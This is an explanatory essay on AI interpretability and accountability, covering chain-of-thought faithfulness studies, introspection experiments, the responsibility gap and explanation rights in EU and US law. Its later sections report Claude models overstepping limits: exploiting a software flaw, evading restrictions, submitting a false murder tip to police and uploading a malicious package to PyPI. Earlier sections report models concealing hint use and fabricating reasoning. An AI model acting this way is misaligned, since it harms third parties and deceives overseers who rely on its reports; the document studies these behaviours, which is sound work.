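Cynthia Rudin thinks people should use models they can understand for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace the model. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and people can't tell which cases are wrong.

An explanation can match the outputs and still be wrong about the reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, with a simple formula that included race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can closely match the outputs of a program that doesn't.

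Rudin's alternative for this task is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

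Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks enter 1% of those facts wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A defendant can check the CORELS prediction in a few seconds. (The rules may still be unfair, but at least people can see what they are arguing about.)

Whether readable models are less accurate depends on the task. Rudin says there is often no significant difference when the data are in tables with meaningful columns. In her own project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. Craven and Shavlik's readable trees also came within three percentage points of the accuracy of the networks they imitated.

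Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. Neural networks were right more often than any other method. But a readable set of rules trained on the same data recommended sending patients with asthma home. These patients had done well in the past only because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and without the readable rules, the doctors might not have noticed it. The networks could have been more dangerous to use despite being more accurate, because their accuracy on past records depended on asthma patients getting intensive care, and doctors who followed their advice would have sent those patients home.

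Nautilus also reports that an insurance company chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff could understand the rules. That choice is available to a company predicting a few outcomes from customer records, but nobody has written, or learned from data, a short list of rules that can translate a letter, fix a program and answer questions about Dallas. A language model's inputs are tokens, which mean little individually, and its output at each step is one of tens of thousands of possible tokens.

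A partial version does exist. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, its computation goes through a layer of concepts. Some of these have labels, such as "sports" or "state elections", while the model learns others by itself and they have no labels. The researchers built a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts and used it in training. The score for each possible token is then an exact sum:

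score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

Because the model actually computes its output this way, the contributions are faithful by design, and someone can suppress a concept and predict the effect on the score. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding the concepts was small and did not grow with scale.

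But the concept layer contains only 4% of the model's weights. The rest is an ordinary network that sets how active each concept is, and the sum doesn't explain how it does that. A label can also be incomplete, for example if the "sports" concept carries hidden information about gender. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Steerling-8B can show that the "state elections" concept raised the score of a particular word, but finding out why that concept was active would require the same kind of research as for any other language model.

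## Does a language model's own account explain its answer?

A user can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas experiment. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

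This is how children learn to add at school, but it doesn't seem to be how Haiku added. The researchers traced the sum with an attribution graph, which showed two calculations running in parallel:

- **A rough total.** Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for totals near 92.
- **An exact last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for totals ending in 5. It works like one entry in a memorised addition table.

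Together, the two results give the right answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The rough total alone is wrong by 3, and the last digit alone would also fit 85 or 105. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where Haiku described carrying the 1.

They also tested the addition-table feature while Haiku was completing a journal citation. Haiku predicted the year 1995 because volume 36 of that journal came out 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

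Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku gave a wrong account because it learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Training adjusted its weights to produce correct totals by whatever method worked. It learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of their own methods in its training data. Other models also add in ways that people don't. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles. The model uses this mechanism for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

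### Reasoning before the answer

Haiku wrote its explanation after it had answered. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing, produce a chain of thought before they answer. A language model uses all the text it has already written to produce each new token, so the chain of thought can be part of the calculation. If Haiku had written "carry the 1" before it answered, it could have used that 1 to work out the tens.

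A chain of thought is more likely to be a faithful explanation than an account written afterwards, and many researchers treat it as faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled papers that used chains of thought and found that about a quarter presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did. The paper argues against treating a chain of thought as an explanation because models often reach their answers by shortcuts that don't appear in it.

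Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought inside Haiku, and only one was faithful. In that one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did compute the square root of 64.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. In the other, the user said they had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer, but a reader would think it had used the cosine to reach that answer.

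The researchers checked this by changing the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning ended at whatever answer was suggested. On the square-root problem, its reasoning sometimes included doubts but always ended at 8, the square root of 64.

The researchers hand-picked these three examples and already suspected what they would find. They also couldn't tell why Haiku used the suggestion at all, because their graphs didn't explain its attention patterns.

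### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can change a suggestion and observe the answer without access to a model's weights, so they can run this kind of test on a much larger scale. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added misleading clues to prompts, such as a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The clues influenced the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for their choices.

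Turpin and colleagues showed that something in the question can affect a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use such results, the experiment ruled out the tempting idea that the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a similar test on reasoning models:

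1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint to save space.

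Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The table shows the earlier results and Young's highest and lowest.

| Model | Test published | Acknowledged the hint |
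|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 2026 | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2026 | 89.9% |

A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Models acknowledged the hint in 53.9% of cases when it was the user's opinion, but in 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

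The figures from different studies are only roughly comparable, because researchers must judge what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not know there had been a hint. The search can't show whether a model acknowledged that the hint had influenced it.

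### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may still describe the rest of the model's reasoning accurately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model does a vast number of calculations in parallel, and no readable text could describe them all. The paper also warns that training models to do well on the test might teach them to mention hints rather than to describe what decided the answer.

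This is a fair objection to treating 25% as the share of a model's reasoning that is true. But the test counts only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If someone asks why the model chose C instead of B, the hint is usually the most important part of the explanation, so omitting it is a serious flaw.

Some chains of thought are also misleading for reasons other than incompleteness. When Haiku wrote down the cosine, it presented a number it had worked out backwards as the result of a forward calculation, in addition to omitting the user's suggestion.

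Similar problems occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to opposite questions and support it with different arguments. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. Someone who saw only one of the arguments might find it reasonable. Reasoning models did better on such tests than other models but were not entirely faithful.

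### When a model needs the working

In another early experiment that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the model's answer changed. The written reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others. If a model gives the same answer with half of its reasoning removed, that half probably didn't affect the answer.

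A model should therefore be more faithful when it can't solve a problem without writing down the steps. Emmons and colleagues found evidence for this in Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested it on 11 models from six families. They chose questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and added hints that pointed to a wrong option. Simple hints gave the option outright. Complex ones required a calculation, such as:

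answer = (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and so on

X is 23 and D is 3, so the total is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which means option C.

With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted option more often than it had chosen that option without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the increase never exceeded 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they wrote out the calculation.

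Models rarely followed complex hints silently. They may have been unable to do the calculation without writing it down, or less inclined to use a hint that took so much work. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A second experiment therefore measured how well each model could decode various hints with and without a chain of thought. Most models had to write out their working to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did not, so better models may need to write down less. Even when models could decode a hint without writing out their working, they usually wrote about it anyway. They left it out less than 30% of the time for every combination of model and type of hint.

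In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR responds to the hint experiments by recommending that we treat a chain of thought less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad it uses for tasks that need memory or planning. A student's rough working may leave out why they chose a method but still show the teacher that they multiplied before they added.

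A scratchpad shows a model's steps only down to a certain level of detail. If a model writes "23 + 3 = 26" and then uses 26 to find the remainder, the text accurately records that step. But it doesn't show how the model added 23 and 3, which it could have done using a rough total and an addition table.

### Asking about an implanted thought

To find out whether models can ever observe what happens inside them, researchers need to know the right answer before they ask. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, describes a way to do this. Researchers put a known concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

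Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word, such as "dust", recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added these numbers to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, detected the injection before writing the word, and gave a coherent answer. The third condition matters because a model that has just written "dust" for no reason could guess from its own text what had happened. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time.

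That is a low rate, but three controls make it hard to dismiss as luck or a habit of agreeing:

- **No injection.** Opus 4.1 and the other publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.
- **Unrelated questions.** Lindsey made the same injections while asking questions to which the model would normally say no. It didn't say yes any more often.
- **Another way to use the word.** The injection might simply make the model want to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an excuse. Lindsey therefore invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

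In one of the stranger failures, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model answered that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Even a successful report may be partly made up. Opus 4.1 often added details that the experiment couldn't check, such as that a thought felt intense or out of place. It also sometimes detected injections of random numbers that didn't represent any concept. The words it named showed no pattern, so it may have noticed something unusual and invented the concept.

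Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. First, a model's description of its internal state must be accurate, which Haiku's account of its addition is not. Second, the description must depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different description. A model trained to call itself a neural network is accurate, but it may just be repeating what it learned. Third, the model must not infer the description from its own output. Fourth, it must internally represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just produce a word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

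In another experiment, Lindsey wrote "bread" as Opus 4.1's answer where the word made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into its activations from before the answer, it said the word was intentional. The model was therefore using a record of its earlier internal state, which is some evidence of introspection. The experiment also shows how someone could make the model sincerely claim a choice it never made.

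Training after the initial prediction stage seems important, since models without it did no better than chance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and the strongest results came when a trained model acted as an assistant.

### What a model can put into words

If models can report only some of their internal states, those states may differ from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues reported such a difference in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside our awareness, and we can talk and reason about something only when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can use.

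The researchers looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. Leaving out a scaling step, they calculated

word scores = output weights × average slopes × activations

The slopes measure how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts. The output weights turn the result into a score for each token. Averaging picks out words the model is generally ready to output, even if it isn't about to output them. The researchers call this part of the model's activity the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such slopes.

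In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" scored highly. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

The J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a typical concept. But swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest at the same strength did so only 5% of the time. The J-space typically held about 25 word patterns at once, although several could belong to one idea.

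Another experiment separated what a model can report from what it does automatically. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
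| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

The model therefore wrote fluent Spanish while reporting that the passage was in French. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers of the first three kinds but barely affected the continuation.

Line lengths gave a similar result. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. When they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65, but the swap did not affect where the model broke the lines.

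These results suggest why Haiku might have been wrong about how it added. Looking up the last digit may be an automatic process that the model can't report, though Gurnee and colleagues studied later models. They found that when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in that order. Opus might be able to report 21 as a step, but that wouldn't explain how it added 4 and 17.

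They also found support for the scratchpad view of chains of thought. When they suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at school maths problems if it had to answer immediately, but its performance fell less if it could write out the steps. It seemed to be writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. Anthropic reports that a model without its J-space could still hold a normal conversation and recall simple facts.

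The method is far from complete and covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. When the researchers swapped countries, animals, months and numbers in a range of questions, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a stronger swap. Number swaps worked poorly, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the theory to arithmetic.

The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine the comparison with the brain. Their commentary isn't entirely independent of the research, because Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions.

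### People make up reasons too

People are also unreliable when they explain why they do things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

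Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about sensible reasons for it, instead of observing what caused it. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of this kind confabulation. Haiku's description of carrying the 1 is similar, since it is the usual explanation of how people add two numbers.

But a person who carries the 1 usually knows they are doing it, because they have to remember the 1 while they add the tens. They are much less able to explain how they recall that 6 + 9 is 15. People and models may both be better at reporting intermediate results than the processes that produce them.

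A model's account is easier to check than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but they couldn't have one shopper make the same choice again with the stockings rearranged and no memory of the first time. Anyone who can run a model can do the equivalent. In the earlier flu example, they could change the date on the record and ask again in a new conversation, repeating each version several times in case the answers vary by chance.

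## Who is accountable for a decision that no one can explain?

A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis from a model may want the hospital to give its reasons, to reconsider, or to pay for the harm. All three seem to depend on an explanation. The hospital can't give reasons it doesn't know, the patient can't dispute reasons nobody has stated, and a court deciding who was at fault usually begins by asking what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that after a failure people expect an account of what happened, and that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible.

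### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed. His premise was that a person can fairly be held responsible only if they had enough control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.

With ordinary products, it is usually clear who had control. The manufacturer specifies what the product will do, and anyone who uses it on those terms takes responsibility for the results. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because people who light candles don't expect them to explode.

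He then imagined a lift that learns by adjusting its own program to the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's owner used the lift as intended. The manufacturer can reply that the program had changed since the lift left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted what it would do that day. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

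Matthias concluded that society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of blame could not close.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Its developers can test the same model their customers will use, which the lift's manufacturer could not do. For such a network, the argument depends on opacity instead. Matthias wrote that people can't look at the information stored in a neural network and can only infer it from the network's behaviour. Researchers can now read some of that information, but not enough to predict which patient a model will misdiagnose.

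### Answering for the choice to use it

The usual reply is that people chose to install the lift and can answer for that choice. They could know that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes leave someone waiting, even if they couldn't foresee this executive's wait. They could also have limited the damage, for example with a fixed rule that the lift must answer every call within five minutes.

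Another of Matthias's examples supports this reply better than it supports his own conclusion. Researchers built a program that looked for lung cancer in microscope images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. They deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame the programmer for the false alarms, provided everyone knew the program's limits. That may be right, but somebody chose that balance of errors, had a reason for it and could defend it to a patient who got a false alarm. Matthias also accepted that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling learning lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

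He didn't think statistics could settle who was responsible. He pointed out that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that doesn't rule out errors. But people often have to answer for risks that they know only as statistics. A drug company may know that one patient in 10,000 will have a severe reaction without knowing which patient or why. It still has to warn doctors, and a court can hold it liable if it doesn't.

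This reply works well when someone was careless about testing, warnings or supervision. If everyone was careful and the machine still caused harm, there may be nobody to blame. This already happens with some accidents, as Matthias noted, and society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Lawmakers can also make a company pay for harm whether or not it was at fault.

A bank that uses a model to refuse someone a loan can say why it uses the model and how often the model is wrong. This defends the bank's policy but doesn't tell the applicant why she was refused, and several laws entitle her to some kind of answer.

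### A right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract, but in those two cases the person must still be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

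Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase gave people the right to an explanation of a particular decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument in two cases about credit scores.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a CJEU case usually called SCHUFA, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

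The German court that referred the case noticed that this could leave the woman with no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The obstacle was secrecy, made worse by dividing the decision between two companies, and nobody had argued that the score was too complex to explain.

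SCHUFA did not settle what a sufficient explanation would contain. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy, and told her only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even indicated that her credit was very good, although the phone company had refused her because of poor credit.

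An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she needed much more:

- the facts about her that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different people receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so she could check the explanation against them.

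The Court of Justice of the European Union, by contrast, held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be short and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. A company can't avoid this duty because its calculations are complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman in the case how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

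This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce for any model it can run. But a counterfactual can be true without revealing the principles the company applied. Suppose a model refuses everyone under 25 who lives in certain postcodes. The company could correctly tell a 24-year-old from one of them that she would have got the contract at 25, without telling her that her postcode also mattered. The Austrian case concerned a score with a formula, so the Court didn't have to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough for a network whose principles nobody can state.

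The word "actually" also makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The Court said that if Dun & Bradstreet had used one profile to assess the woman and sent her a different one, it would have to explain how it reached the result it actually used. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which normally denied people access in such cases.

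### Article 86 and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. People who think a decision made about them using a high-risk AI system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit assessment. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human made the final decision with a system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

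A lender might satisfy Article 86 by saying that a model rated the applicant high risk, that a loan officer confirmed the refusal, and that her existing debts were the main reason. The lender wouldn't have to describe the model's internal calculations, but it would still need a reliable way to know that her debts were the main reason. Article 86 also allows exceptions in other laws, so a company could try to cite secrecy as well as complexity as grounds for withholding an explanation.

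It is less clear when the right begins. The AI Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in Annex III. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the general date has not changed, and that the amendment postpones only certain obligations and types of system.

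Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains most of the rules on high-risk systems, so someone refused a loan in December 2026 could argue that the right to an explanation has applied since August. The lender could answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, whose rules don't apply until December 2027. Until a court or lawmakers settle the question, people can safely rely only on the later date.

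### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or say how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The rule applies whether a person or a model makes the decision.

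Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives an applicant must be factors it actually used, and they must include all the principal ones. If a car's age counted against an applicant, the lender must say so even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. A short list is enough, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

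Even in a simple points system, the principal reasons aren't obvious. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant needs 60 points to pass.

| | Income | Years in job | Existing debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
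| Average of those who just passed | 24 | 20 | 18 | 62 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 18 | 22 | 75 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant was furthest behind on years in the job, by 10 points. Compared with everyone, she was furthest behind on income, by 15 points. Both answers are correct, and a lender could give either as the main reason.

Unlike a points system, a neural network doesn't give each factor its own number of points. A lender that uses one therefore has to estimate each factor's effect, usually with an attribution method, and different methods may give conflicting scores. This makes complexity the main obstacle here. Trade secrecy matters less, because a lender can name four factors without revealing its formula.

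The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees many lenders, said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to simply pick the closest reason from a standard form. If a lender lowered someone's credit limit because of their purchases, for example, "purchasing history" would generally be too vague.

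These circulars only interpreted the law, and the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB has since moved away from relying on guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders may now have less reason to expect strict enforcement, but an applicant can still sue.

### A secret score in a criminal sentence

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed sentencing judges to consider a risk score that nobody in court could explain, although courts normally require better reasons for sending someone to prison than for refusing them a phone contract.

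Police arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee from an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, and mentioned that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't find out how the program weighed the facts about him.

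The court ruled against him. It reasoned that the score came from public records and his own answers, and that he had been able to check both. Checking them let him correct any mistakes, but he still couldn't argue that the program had given some fact too much weight.

The court also limited how judges may use the scores. A judge can't use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must have other reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a score must include written warnings, including that the company won't disclose how it weighs the facts and that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS overstates the risk posed by members of minorities. In effect, the judge has to explain the sentence without anyone having to explain the score. The warnings also give no guidance on how much to discount the score.

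Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but was troubled by how little the court understood about COMPAS. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. Its developer had offered to submit a brief, but the court turned it down. The obstacle in that case was secrecy, but a court faced with a deep neural network could order full disclosure and still have the same questions.

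### Rules about developers instead of outputs

Recent American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious problems, but not to explain individual outputs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. It requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other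 state had required.

An auditor can do much of this work without understanding a model's weights, by checking whether the company ran the tests it promised, acted on the results and reported what went wrong. This matches the reply to Matthias, because it makes people answer for how they build and supervise a model. But the company largely writes its own framework, so it could pass an audit by keeping modest promises. An audit also doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her.

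### The false murder tip

The laws on frontier AI are based on the assumptions that a company can find out what its models have done and that this is worth knowing even if nobody can explain why they did it. An investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 tested both assumptions.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data and evaded limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders couldn't check most of the cases.

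Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

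The news reports give enough dates to reconstruct what followed:

- **18 July.** The model submitted the tip at about 11.30 at night, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).
- **28 September.** Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs.
- **7 October.** Anthropic told the police, who had not known about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.
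- **9 October.** Anthropic published its report.

Anthropic had the model's instructions and the text it submitted, and the police had their own copy of the tip, so there is little doubt about what happened.

The reason is much less certain. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The term describes a pattern without explaining its cause, and it doesn't seem to fit the tip very well. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

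Perhaps the model sent a tip because that was the most obvious example of something a person might do on that page. Researchers could test this by running the task many times with different instructions. If the model stopped submitting forms when told that real people would read them, researchers would know that the missing instruction mattered, but not why the model hadn't treated a false murder tip as destructive.

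### When a record of reasoning misleads

Anthropic had recently learned how easy it is to be wrong about why a model did something. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

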